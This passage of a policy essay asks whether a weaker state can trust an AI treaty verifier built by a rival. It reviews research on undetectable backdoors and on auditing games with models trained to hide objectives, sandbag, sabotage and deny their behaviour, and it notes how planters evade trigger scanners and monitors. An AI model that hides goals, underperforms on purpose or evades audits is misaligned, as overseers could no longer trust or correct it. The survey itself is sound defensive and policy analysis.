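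One defence is to train several new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers. The trigger is rare, so most samples won't contain it, and the models trained on those samples will learn only the ordinary behaviour. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about the input being checked, the defender raises an alarm.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of about

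1 − *c* × *d* × ε,

where *c* is a constant and *d* is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. Specifically, *d* is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. For neural networks, this number tends to grow with the number of weights. If *d* were a billion, the defence would be reliable only against backdoors that affected far fewer than one ordinary input in a billion, and B could not test enough logs to know whether this was the case.

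With realistic computing power, the defence works for any type of model whose behaviour an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Some simple types have quicker defences. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence works for general computer circuits of moderate size, because a builder can obfuscate them.

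A treaty verifier would fail the game's most important condition, that the trigger is random, because A would choose its own trigger. Christiano and colleagues explain that letting the attacker choose the trigger makes defence impossible in their setting, because the original and the backdoored model become interchangeable. If two models disagree about one chosen input, the defender cannot tell which gives the altered answer.

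The defence also has to examine each input as it arrives. B cannot see A's logs, so the detector would have to run inside A's facility, and both states would have to trust that program too. B would also need to train models that could learn the verifier's job from examples, and if it could do that well, it might not need A's verifier.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender with access to the whole training process might be able to find a trigger despite obfuscation. That would help B only if A disclosed all of it, and a dishonest builder would leave out the part that could reveal the trigger.

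### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead propose removing backdoors without first trying to detect them. They compare this to handwashing, which people do without checking for germs and which does no harm if their hands are already clean.

Their method builds on an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and that it is wrong on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To work out 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, such as 80, and asks three questions:

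- 37 + 80, which gives 17.
- 45 − 80, which gives 65.
- 17 + 65, which gives 82.

This is the correct answer to 37 + 45, but the user never asked the program that question, so a wrong answer planted there would have had no effect. Each round of three questions goes wrong at most 45 percent of the time, so repeating the round with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

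Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this idea to machine learning. They query the suspect model on random inputs and combine its answers into a new answer for the input that matters. They prove that the result is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The method needs no access to the weights, and it works even against backdoors that are impossible to detect. The proofs have four main conditions, and a treaty verifier meets at most one of them:

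| Condition | Would a treaty verifier meet it? |
|---|---|
| The suspect model is accurate on ordinary inputs | Partly. B can test it on logs whose true status B knows, but A's real logs may differ from these. |
| Every possible input is equally likely | No. Real logs are a tiny and highly patterned share of all possible texts. |
| The correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear or polynomial formula | No. Whether a project aims to attack networks depends on meaning and purpose. |
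| The attacker does not control which inputs are typical | No. A writes its own logs. |

Better techniques may relax some of these conditions, but some assumption about the inputs and the correct answers will still be needed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that without one, cleaning a suspect model with queries alone takes about as much data as training a new one.

The defence by Christiano and colleagues lets the attacker decide which inputs are typical but not which one is the trigger, while the one by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues lets the attacker choose the input to be judged but not which inputs are typical. A host under inspection can choose both the typical inputs and the trigger, because it writes all its own records and can decide which of them to doctor.

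Both defences also work best on simple tasks. If the rule between A and B were simple enough for these defences, the two states could replace the verifier with a short program they could both read.

B could also average the verifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each log. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can neutralise backdoors that depend on small changes to the input, provided the correct answer does not change abruptly between similar inputs. Averaging fails if the builder knows how large the alterations will be and prepares a backdoor that survives them. A would know their size, because both states would have to agree on the inspection procedure in advance.

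### The builder's advantage and the stronger state's advantage

Where a cryptographic guarantee holds, whoever built the model has the advantage, whether or not they are the stronger state, because they have a secret key. The auditor's skill makes almost no difference. The guarantee also covers AI auditors, since they too are algorithms with limited computing power. If A could guess a million times faster than B in the earlier example, its chance of triggering the backdoor in a billion years would still be only about one in ten million.

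Suppose B builds a verifier, uses it in its own facility, and allows A only to query it. B could hide a backdoor in it using standard digital signatures, which are available to everyone, so B does not need to be near A's level in AI. The black-box theorem applies even if A has the best auditors in the world. If A is the builder and host instead, B is in the position A was in. In both cases, the inspector would be relying on the builder's honesty.

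The risk is greatest when the host built the verifier, because the guarantee is much less useful to any other builder. A backdoor that requires a secret signature works only if somebody puts the signature into the records. If A built the model that inspects B, A would have to smuggle the signature into B's logs to cause a false accusation. A could instead use a trigger that occurs naturally in B's logs, but B might then find it while testing the model on its own records.

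A's greater skill matters in the cases that the theorems leave open. The most important is an ordinary language model whose weights the auditor can examine. If both states hand over their weights, A's better auditors may find B's backdoors while B's auditors miss A's. Only experiments can show how large this difference is. Skill also matters because the theorems show only that a perfectly hidden backdoor can exist, and a careless builder may leave traces that a good auditor would recognise.

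A could also gain an advantage by breaking the assumptions behind the proofs. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody expected neural networks to compromise standardised cryptography. By December, AI companies had announced weaknesses in cryptography already in use. A secret discovery of this kind might let A find B's backdoors while B still believed they were undetectable.

How much such a discovery would help A depends on the theorem. The black-box result needs only some one-way function, so if A broke one signature scheme, B could switch to another once it found out. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, breaking the lattice assumption would not reveal the backdoor, because the proof that nobody can detect it does not use that assumption. The break would let A find matching inputs of its own, but A could do the same in an honest model. Stealing B's secret key would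 probably be easier for A than breaking the cryptography, so the two states' skill at espionage may matter more than their mathematical ability.

The access the two states agree on can therefore matter more than the gap in their AI capabilities. With only black-box access, A's lead in auditing gives it almost no protection against a backdoor that B planted. A's lead helps it again if both states have full access to the weights, and B then has more to fear than A. B still has no reason to accept less access to a verifier that A built, because querying alone could never rule out a backdoor.

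## How audit success depends on skill, access and tools

The theorems leave open whether an auditor who has the weights of an ordinary language model can find what its builder hid there. Researchers test this by having one group train hidden behaviour into a model and another try to find it without knowing what it is. The results vary widely. In one test, an auditor classified every model correctly in two hours. In another, a team got most of its models wrong after 240 hours of work.

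### Blind auditing games

Marks and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and then to hide this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave an AI agent the same challenge. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help an auditor work out what a model's internal calculations represent. Working alone, it found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent.

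Interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning the auditing game, and both need access that a model's builder can refuse. The auditing agent's success rates may overstate how well it would do on other models, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

Extra computing power helped only up to a point. If four agents each had an independent 13 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling many agents did no better than that, perhaps because they missed the same things or because the system could not identify which finding was right.

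Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder task. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability, and a verifier that overlooked violations only in A's records would be doing something similar. A "red team" prepared five models: two that sandbagged on some tests and three honest ones that could have harmless quirks that looked suspicious. The team of three or four auditors had the models' weights, a weaker model they knew to be honest, and 160 person-hours. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models.

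The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

False accusations on this scale would make an audit nearly useless to B, which would reject most of the honest verifiers A offered. The results are better for removing sabotage, which B might care about more than detecting it. Training on the right task always removed the sandbagging, but training on other tasks did not. B never sees A's real records, so it could not tell whether its training examples were close enough to them. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to repair than other sandbagging models.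 A builder who expected retraining could prepare for it, as the 2022 theorems on persistent backdoors show.

The red team's effort also mattered. In a practice round, it made only a token attempt to win, and the auditors had 40 person-hours. Questioning these simpler models and reading their answers mostly worked, but the auditors still missed one of the two sandbaggers.

Auditors did best against models that did not try to conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They prepared five models and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within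 two hours.

The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. Because Bowman and the agent had the same material, this is good evidence that an expert's judgement matters.

Bowman also had an advantage that B would lack, because Anthropic knows what its own work looks like, while B can only guess at the contents of A's logs. This matters because the saboteurs mostly misbehaved on work that looked like Anthropic's own, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the saboteurs would be hard to distinguish from honest models without data from such settings.

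### AI agents as auditors

A state with few experts might hope to use AI agents to audit models instead. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, into the model in four ways. They also trained each version not to admit its behaviour when asked.

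The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the suspect model, and 58.0 percent of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings of texts, had the suspect model continue them, and gave the agent all the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two-thirds of investigations it never tried to write any. The agent had the same access in both cases, so a large part of the gain came from how Sheshadri and colleagues built the tool.

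Tools that examine the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One of the five, meant to make the suspect model more honest, reduced the agent's success rate across all models to 22.3 percent because the suspect model often reported faults it did not have.

How the builders trained the model affected success about as much as the best tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The tools helped least on the hardest group, whose builders had done the most to prevent discovery. No tool improved on plain conversation there by more than 2.1 percentage points.

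These figures are a poor estimate of B's chances. They may be too low, because current models are much stronger than Haiku 4.5 and might make better use of the tools. But the scoring was generous, and many of the behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary conversation, whereas a treaty backdoor would not. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one.

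### Scanners that search for the trigger

Some tools look specifically for backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they built at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It works in three steps:

- It prompts the model in 510 ways that tend to make it repeat its training data. Backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor.
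- It collects phrases that keep recurring in these outputs.
- It feeds the phrases back to the model and looks for signs of a trigger, such as a sudden narrowing in the range of likely answers.

Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and that the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor that always produces "compliant" would be one of these. But the scanner may miss other kinds, and Microsoft recommends using it only as one defence among several.

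The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a much larger scale, with about 800 backdoored models of one billion to 70 billion parameters. Some resemble a treaty verifier in that they label messages "safe" or "unsafe", but a planted trigger makes them label harmful messages "safe". In the largest model, the most effective of these triggers worked 96 percent of the time.

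In the most successful method, the auditor added each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments to a set of test messages and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of candidates and told the auditor which bad behaviour to look for. Methods that had to construct the trigger never found it.

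False leads were common because many inputs that nobody planted can make a model misbehave. In one safety classifier, 97 percent of randomly chosen candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most false leads by measuring how each candidate interacted with the model's weights, but they found no method that reliably exposes every backdoor. They expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on the model recognising its situation, which no list of words would reveal. For example, a verifier might misbehave whenever its input looked like a real inspection.

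Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was adapted from, without running the suspect model. It looks for words that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. In a separate check, an adjusted version raised no false alarms on six clean models, but six is a very small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in three would still pass this check about 9 percent of the time ((2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09).

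Khilar then tried to defeat the method. An attacker who knew the test and trained the model to evade it reduced detection to zero without weakening the backdoor. Size is another obstacle. Khilar cites an earlier method, based on weights alone, that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at seven billion (guessing scores 0.5). A verifier able to understand a rival's research would probably have far more than seven billion parameters.

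Haselhorst and colleagues had more success against an informed planter. They train a clean public model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. The test prompts do not need to contain the trigger, because prompts with a related meaning also produce unusually large differences.

The method was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it placed relevant prompts among its ten most suspicious groups. It scored 0.74 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and 0.34 for one that responded to a fixed code word. A random ranking would score about 0.01 in both cases. If A used an odd sequence of job names as its trigger, the method's score would probably be closer to 0.34 than to 0.74, because few ordinary prompts have a related meaning.

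Haselhorst and colleagues simulated a planter who tried to evade the method, knowing how it worked but not which prompts the auditor would use. The planter could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. Khilar's planter could train directly against the exact measurement. The two methods differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that B should keep some details of its tests secret from A.

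Other tools monitor a model for triggers while it is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one that reads the internal activity of a backdoored model and reports a score of over 99 percent, which means that a random triggered input almost always looked more suspicious than a random ordinary one. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, similar tools correctly flagged one sandbagger but also wrongly flagged honest models. Like the defence by Christiano and colleagues, such a tool would have to run inside A's facility.

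### How a larger capability gap affects oversight

Unlike these experiments, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the difference in ability between the two sides. It had many pairs of language models play four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* in a game and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

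1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

The overseer has a 50 percent chance of success when the ratings are equal, 24 percent when it is 200 points behind, and 9 percent when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly skill in each game rises with general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A 400-point lead in these general ratings can mean a larger or smaller lead in a particular game.

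They then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one that was 400 points stronger in general ability. The trusted model could do this in stages, first checking a slightly stronger model, which would then check the next, and every stage would have to succeed. The estimates below use the number of stages that gives the best chance of success.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
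|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw planted in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These percentages are projected from fitted trends, not measured in matches at that gap, and they fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks safest only because a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

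Backdoor Code is the most obviously relevant to auditing, and its results are less alarming than the 10 percent figure suggests. In the matches that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers won not much more than 50 percent of the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

The trends also show that safety can change even if the gap between A and B stays constant. In Backdoor Code, extra general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, so B would gradually lose ground in a similar contest if both states improved at the same rate. In the other three games, extra ability helped the overseer more, so B would gain ground.

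Nobody knows which pattern an audit of a treaty verifier would follow. The overseer in Backdoor Code reads a program written for a coding exercise, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the planted flaws are often obvious to people. B would have to search billions of weights, but it could take months and use specialised tools. The 10 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of B's chance of success, but it does show that in at least one contest between hiding and finding, the stronger side benefits more from being stronger.

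### How a state might differ from a research team

Researchers planted the hidden behaviour in all these tests, and a state would probably be harder to catch. In most of the tests, the researchers used brief additional training on a narrow task. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviour planted this way may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops more gradually. A state that controlled the whole training process could plant a backdoor much earlier.

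State A could also run every published scanner on its model before handing it over, and keep changing the model until it passed. State B would then learn little from a clean result on any scanner A also had.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list states among the main actors who might tamper with advanced AI systems. They describe backdoors that activate only when several conditions hold at once, so the developer's own tests never trigger them. They report that in 2025 a single security researcher planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by putting text in public code repositories, and they expect that a state could do far more. They consider model auditing methods still significantly underdeveloped.

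Unlike a research team, A would have to get the trigger into real records and keep the backdoor working for years while B's methods improved. B could keep a copy of the weights and scan it again with each new tool. No experiment has tested how well a backdoor planted today would evade the scanners of five years from now.

### Which of the three the weaker state lacks

No experiment has varied skill, access and tools separately on the same hidden behaviour, so ranking them involves judgement. The evidence suggests that access matters most for a treaty verifier and that tools are the easiest to hand over.

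B can already obtain many of the tools. Sheshadri, Hughes, Taylor, Haselhorst and their colleagues have all released code or models, as has Khilar, so B's auditors can practise on hundreds of models with known hidden behaviour. A may have better tools that it keeps secret. If A offered to share them, B would have to check that they could detect A's own backdoors. Even good tools made almost no difference on the hardest models in AuditBench.

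Skill is harder to transfer. A could lend experts, but they would be examining their own government's work, so B needs its own experts. Bowman's success shows how much a good auditor can add to an automated system. But the auditors in the sandbagging game were also specialists, and they did worse than chance, so B could still fail against a determined builder even if its auditors were as skilled as A's.

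Auditors can find almost no sign of a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger by conversing with the model, and the scanners that look for unknown triggers all need the model's weights. AuditBench's agent did best with tools that only exchanged text with the model, but this doesn't show that access matters little, because the models it tested often displayed their hidden behaviour in normal use.

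The weights alone are often not enough. In the experiments, auditors also benefited from four other kinds of access:

- the training data, which helped Anthropic's agent find the hidden goal
- a trusted earlier version of the model, which Khilar's method requires
- permission to train copies of the model, which exposed a sandbagger that other methods had missed
- realistic examples of the work the model will do, which helped expose Anthropic's saboteurs.

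A could hand over the first three immediately, while B could get them on its own only through espionage. But A could cheat by removing the incriminating examples from the training data or by supplying an earlier version that already contained the backdoor, so B would still need enough skill to check what A gave it.

Realistic examples are the hardest to provide because they would have to resemble the secret records that the verifier exists to protect. A could release old logs from projects that are no longer sensitive, but it would choose which logs B saw.

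A has good reasons to refuse such access to its best model. It would lose much less by building the verifier from an older model and giving B full access to it. The older model would be worse at interpreting A's newest research, so B would be accepting a less capable verifier in exchange for being able to examine it more thoroughly.

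## Whether the weaker state can accept a verifier it cannot fully audit

State B will probably never be certain that a verifier built by state A works as A claims. B can still rationally accept one if the agreement is valuable enough, B has a realistic chance of eventually finding any backdoor, and A would suffer if B found one. But there is also a serious argument for refusing.

### The argument for refusing

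The argument applies to the most dangerous arrangement, in which A builds the verifier and is also the host:

1. B cannot tell an honest verifier from one with a backdoor.
2. A gains if it can break the agreement while the verifier reports "compliant".
3. A expects no punishment for planting a backdoor, because B will not find it.
4. B should therefore expect a backdoor and refuse the verifier.

An honest A suffers too, because it cannot show that it is honest. No published study makes exactly this argument, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes the underlying danger that a state could slip "verification backdoors" into tools that rivals develop together, and then feign compliance. It says these backdoors would probably be much harder to hide in some tools than in others.

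Economists call a similar problem the market for lemons. Suppose that half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half $2,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will then offer at most the average, $6,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars, or "lemons", remain. Similarly, a suspicious B might demand so much access that an honest A walks away, while a dishonest A stays because it expects to profit from cheating.

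Used cars still sell, partly because sellers offer warranties, which cost less to offer on a good car. A could offer something similar by letting B keep a signed copy of the weights and agreeing to a penalty if anyone ever finds a backdoor in them. An honest A would lose little by doing this, but a dishonest A would be taking a risk unless it was sure nobody could find the backdoor.

The comparison is also limited because a car is already good or bad when it reaches the market, whereas A chooses whether to plant a backdoor, and B can influence that choice.

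### What a clean audit tells B

Even an imperfect audit helps B, the weaker state, judge whether the verifier has a backdoor. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it does, and B's audit catches 90 percent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such verifiers, 200 would have backdoors, and the audit would miss 20 of them. It would also pass the 800 without backdoors. So 20 of the 820 that passed, or 2.4 percent, would have backdoors.

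If the audit catches only 10 percent of backdoors, 180 of the 980 that pass have one, or 18.4 percent. In general, if *p* is B's initial estimate and *d* is the chance that the audit catches a backdoor, the probability that remains after a clean audit is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

How low this has to be depends on what B stands to gain and lose. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, an honest verifier is worth 1 to B and one with a backdoor costs it 9. If *q* is the remaining probability of a backdoor, B's expected gain from accepting is

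(1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 1 − 10*q*.

This is positive if *q* is below 10 percent, so B should accept the verifier after the strong audit and refuse it after the weak one. If B initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 20 percent, the audit has to catch at least 56 percent of backdoors for B to accept.

| B's initial estimate of a backdoor | After a clean audit that catches 10% | After one that catches 50% | After one that catches 90% |
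|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

With these stakes, B's initial trust in A matters as much as the audit. If B initially sees a 5 percent chance that A has backdoored the verifier, it can accept the verifier without an audit, but at 50 percent it needs an audit that catches about 89 percent of backdoors.

But B will not know how good its audit is, because no published experiment has involved a state hiding a backdoor from a rival. If B thinks its audit is equally likely to catch 90 percent or 10 percent of backdoors, it should treat the rate as 50 percent. The remaining probability of a backdoor is then 11.1 percent, which is just too high.

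Real audits also raise false alarms. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors at first accused every honest model of sandbagging. Suppose B's audit catches 90 percent of backdoors but also flags half of the verifiers that have none. If B initially put the chance of a backdoor at 20 percent, a flagged verifier would have only a 31 percent chance of containing one, so most of the verifiers B rejected would be honest.

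Governments use political judgement, not calculation, to decide how much uncertainty to accept from a verifier. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

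Daley adds that opponents of an agreement can exploit real uncertainty by treating every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Opponents in B could use the theorems about undetectable backdoors in this way, even though they do not cover ordinary language models whose weights an auditor can examine.

### Comparing the verifier with no agreement

The argument for refusing treats refusal as safe, but without a verifier B may face an arms race against a stronger rival. If an honest verifier is worth *V* to B and one with a backdoor costs *L*, B should accept when the probability of a backdoor is below

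*V* ÷ (*V* + *L*).

With *V* = 1 and *L* = 9, this gives the 10 percent threshold. If an arms race were so dangerous that an honest verifier was worth 9 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the AI, so both sides would be much better off avoiding it. The more they stand to gain from cooperating, the less confident each needs to be that the other is complying, so verification could be "far from perfect".

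B can also reduce *L*, the loss it would suffer if deceived. A verifier with a backdoor does the most harm if B relies on it completely, cancels its own research and neglects its defences. If B keeps protecting its networks as if A might be cheating, it loses less when a verdict is false, but it gives up some of the savings that made an agreement attractive.

In arms control, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a formal version of the point that verification need not be perfect. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another can monitor it. The monitoring has to meet two requirements:

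- **Transparency:** the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter the monitored state from cheating.
- **Security:** the information revealed must not give the monitoring state so much military advantage that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, even if cheating would be fast and decisive. The monitored state could allow more access until the chance of detection was high enough, and detection would never have to be certain. In practice, more access usually reveals other secrets too, so sometimes no level of monitoring can detect cheating reliably enough without revealing too much.

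A shared verifier could make the tradeoff between transparency and security much easier, because it can read all of the stronger state's records and reveal only one bit, such as whether that state is complying. But the weaker state can trust that bit only if it examines the verifier, and to do that it may need the stronger state's weights, training data and methods. The same conflict then arises over the verifier instead of the records.

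Coe and Vaynman's reassuring result also assumes that the monitored state can make detection as likely as necessary by granting more access. Extra access to the weights would not help against a backdoor that no feasible audit can find, so A would have to open some of its records instead.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq suggests that B should be cautious about concluding that A is hiding a backdoor if A refuses access. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. Inspections therefore never reassured the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

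In a later book, Vaynman finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

### When subversion pays for A

B's estimate that A has planted a backdoor should depend on whether A would benefit from planting one. Let *d* be the chance that B detects the backdoor, *G* what A gains if B does not, and *C* what A loses if B does, both compared with honest compliance. Subversion pays when

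(1 − *d*)*G* > *dC*.

This is equivalent to *d* being less than *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*). If A would lose nine times as much from being caught as it could gain, a detection rate above 10 percent deters it. The weak audit in the earlier example could therefore be good enough. It left an 18.4 percent chance of a backdoor only because B's initial estimate was 20 percent, and that estimate should be much lower if B knows that the audit deters A.

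The result depends heavily on *C*. If A would lose nothing from being caught, subversion pays at any detection rate below 100 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates a deterrence threshold for an agreement to pause frontier AI development. In the worked example, each state receives 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances without a response, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and the race resumes. So *G* is 0.7, *C* is 1.5, and deterrence requires a detection rate of

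0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%.

A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. If B accepts a verifier on this basis, it relies on A making the same calculation, but A may value the gains from cheating more than B thinks. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration.

A may not gain from subversion. Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best by advancing while its rival holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* instead describes a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to break the agreement only if it believes the other is doing so. The trust dilemma plausibly describes a ban on AI that might escape everyone's control, if both governments take that danger seriously. It is a less plausible description of a ban on AI models that break into foreign networks, because A could control such a model and use it against B.

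A's lead may make it less tempted to cheat, because a pause preserves the lead, although the lead also affects A's incentives in the opposite direction. Gan's main example assumes that the two states would have equal shares of strategic control after a race. If A instead expects 60 percent and B 40 percent, the same formulas give a required detection rate of 17 percent to deter A and 43 percent to deter B. This reasoning would not apply to the ban on hacking models, which does not freeze A's lead.

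But the lead also makes B's threats less credible. After catching A, B must want to respond, and rejoining a race it expects to lose may not be worth the cost and danger. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, rejoining is worthwhile for B only if it expects to get more than a third of the strategic control. If B is too far behind for that, it needs another way to punish A.

The weaker state may have a way to respond to a violation. It can be far behind in AI and still have nuclear weapons, or exports that its rival depends on. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for sanctions, limited strikes and war as well as counter-arming. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical future in which a US company builds a system that can automate almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The United States then accepts an agreement under which China mostly monitors American development.

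Research on verification often leaves the punishment for violations unspecified. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement, does not identify what response would deter states from violating a treaty. Without some estimate of that response, B cannot work out how good its audit needs to be.

### Covert adversaries

In cryptography, a *covert adversary* is a party that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Aumann and Lindell (2009) introduced the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* because they thought it realistically described parties in many business, political and diplomatic settings. The two standard assumptions seemed unsuitable for many of these. Assuming that parties follow the rules but try to learn more than they should is too trusting, while protecting against parties that will do anything to cheat takes a lot of computation.

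Some cryptographic protocols have a *deterrence factor*, the minimum chance of catching an attempt to cheat. In one method, a party prepares ten scrambled copies of a computation. The other party opens nine at random to check them and uses the tenth. A party that rigs one copy has a 90 percent chance of being caught. This method takes much less computation than one that prevents cheating entirely.

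Opening randomly chosen copies to check for rigging is similar to the random selection that MacArthur and colleagues proposed for nuclear equipment. It works because anyone who opens a rigged copy can see that something is wrong, which lets Aumann and Lindell prove the probability that cheating is caught, which they call the deterrence factor. Nobody can prove this probability for an audit of a large language model, so a shared verifier can use the reasoning about deterrence from cryptography but can't guarantee a detection rate.

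*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the concept of covert adversaries to AI treaties. An openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes, but a covert cheater has to evade every check every time. An inspector can therefore combine several imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. A capable cheater can reduce that risk by practising in secret on a replica of the system.

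Other intelligence can provide some of these checks. A backdoor may fool the verifier, but it does not hide the forbidden project from spies or whistleblowers. Suppose that B's audit has a 10 percent chance of catching the backdoor and B's intelligence services have an independent 30 percent chance of discovering the project in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%.

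The two checks together are enough to deter cheating in Gan's main example, although neither would be enough alone. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff in less than a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, which states could combine so that some make up for the weaknesses of others.

However, spying is least useful for the rules that most need a shared verifier. Coe and Vaynman describe how the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars, which spies could count, but not air or ground forces. They note that warships should also be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance. The ban on hacking models covers a cyber weapon, and B's spies might see a busy data centre without learning what was being trained there.

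Repeated inspections may not help much either. Scher and Thiergart point out that a filter on an AI system's inputs and outputs could miss most forbidden uses and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably involve many of them. If the filter had an independent 1 percent chance of catching each of 500 forbidden uses, it would almost certainly catch at least one. But a backdoor could make the verifier fail in the same way every time, so 500 inspections might reveal no more than a single inspection would.

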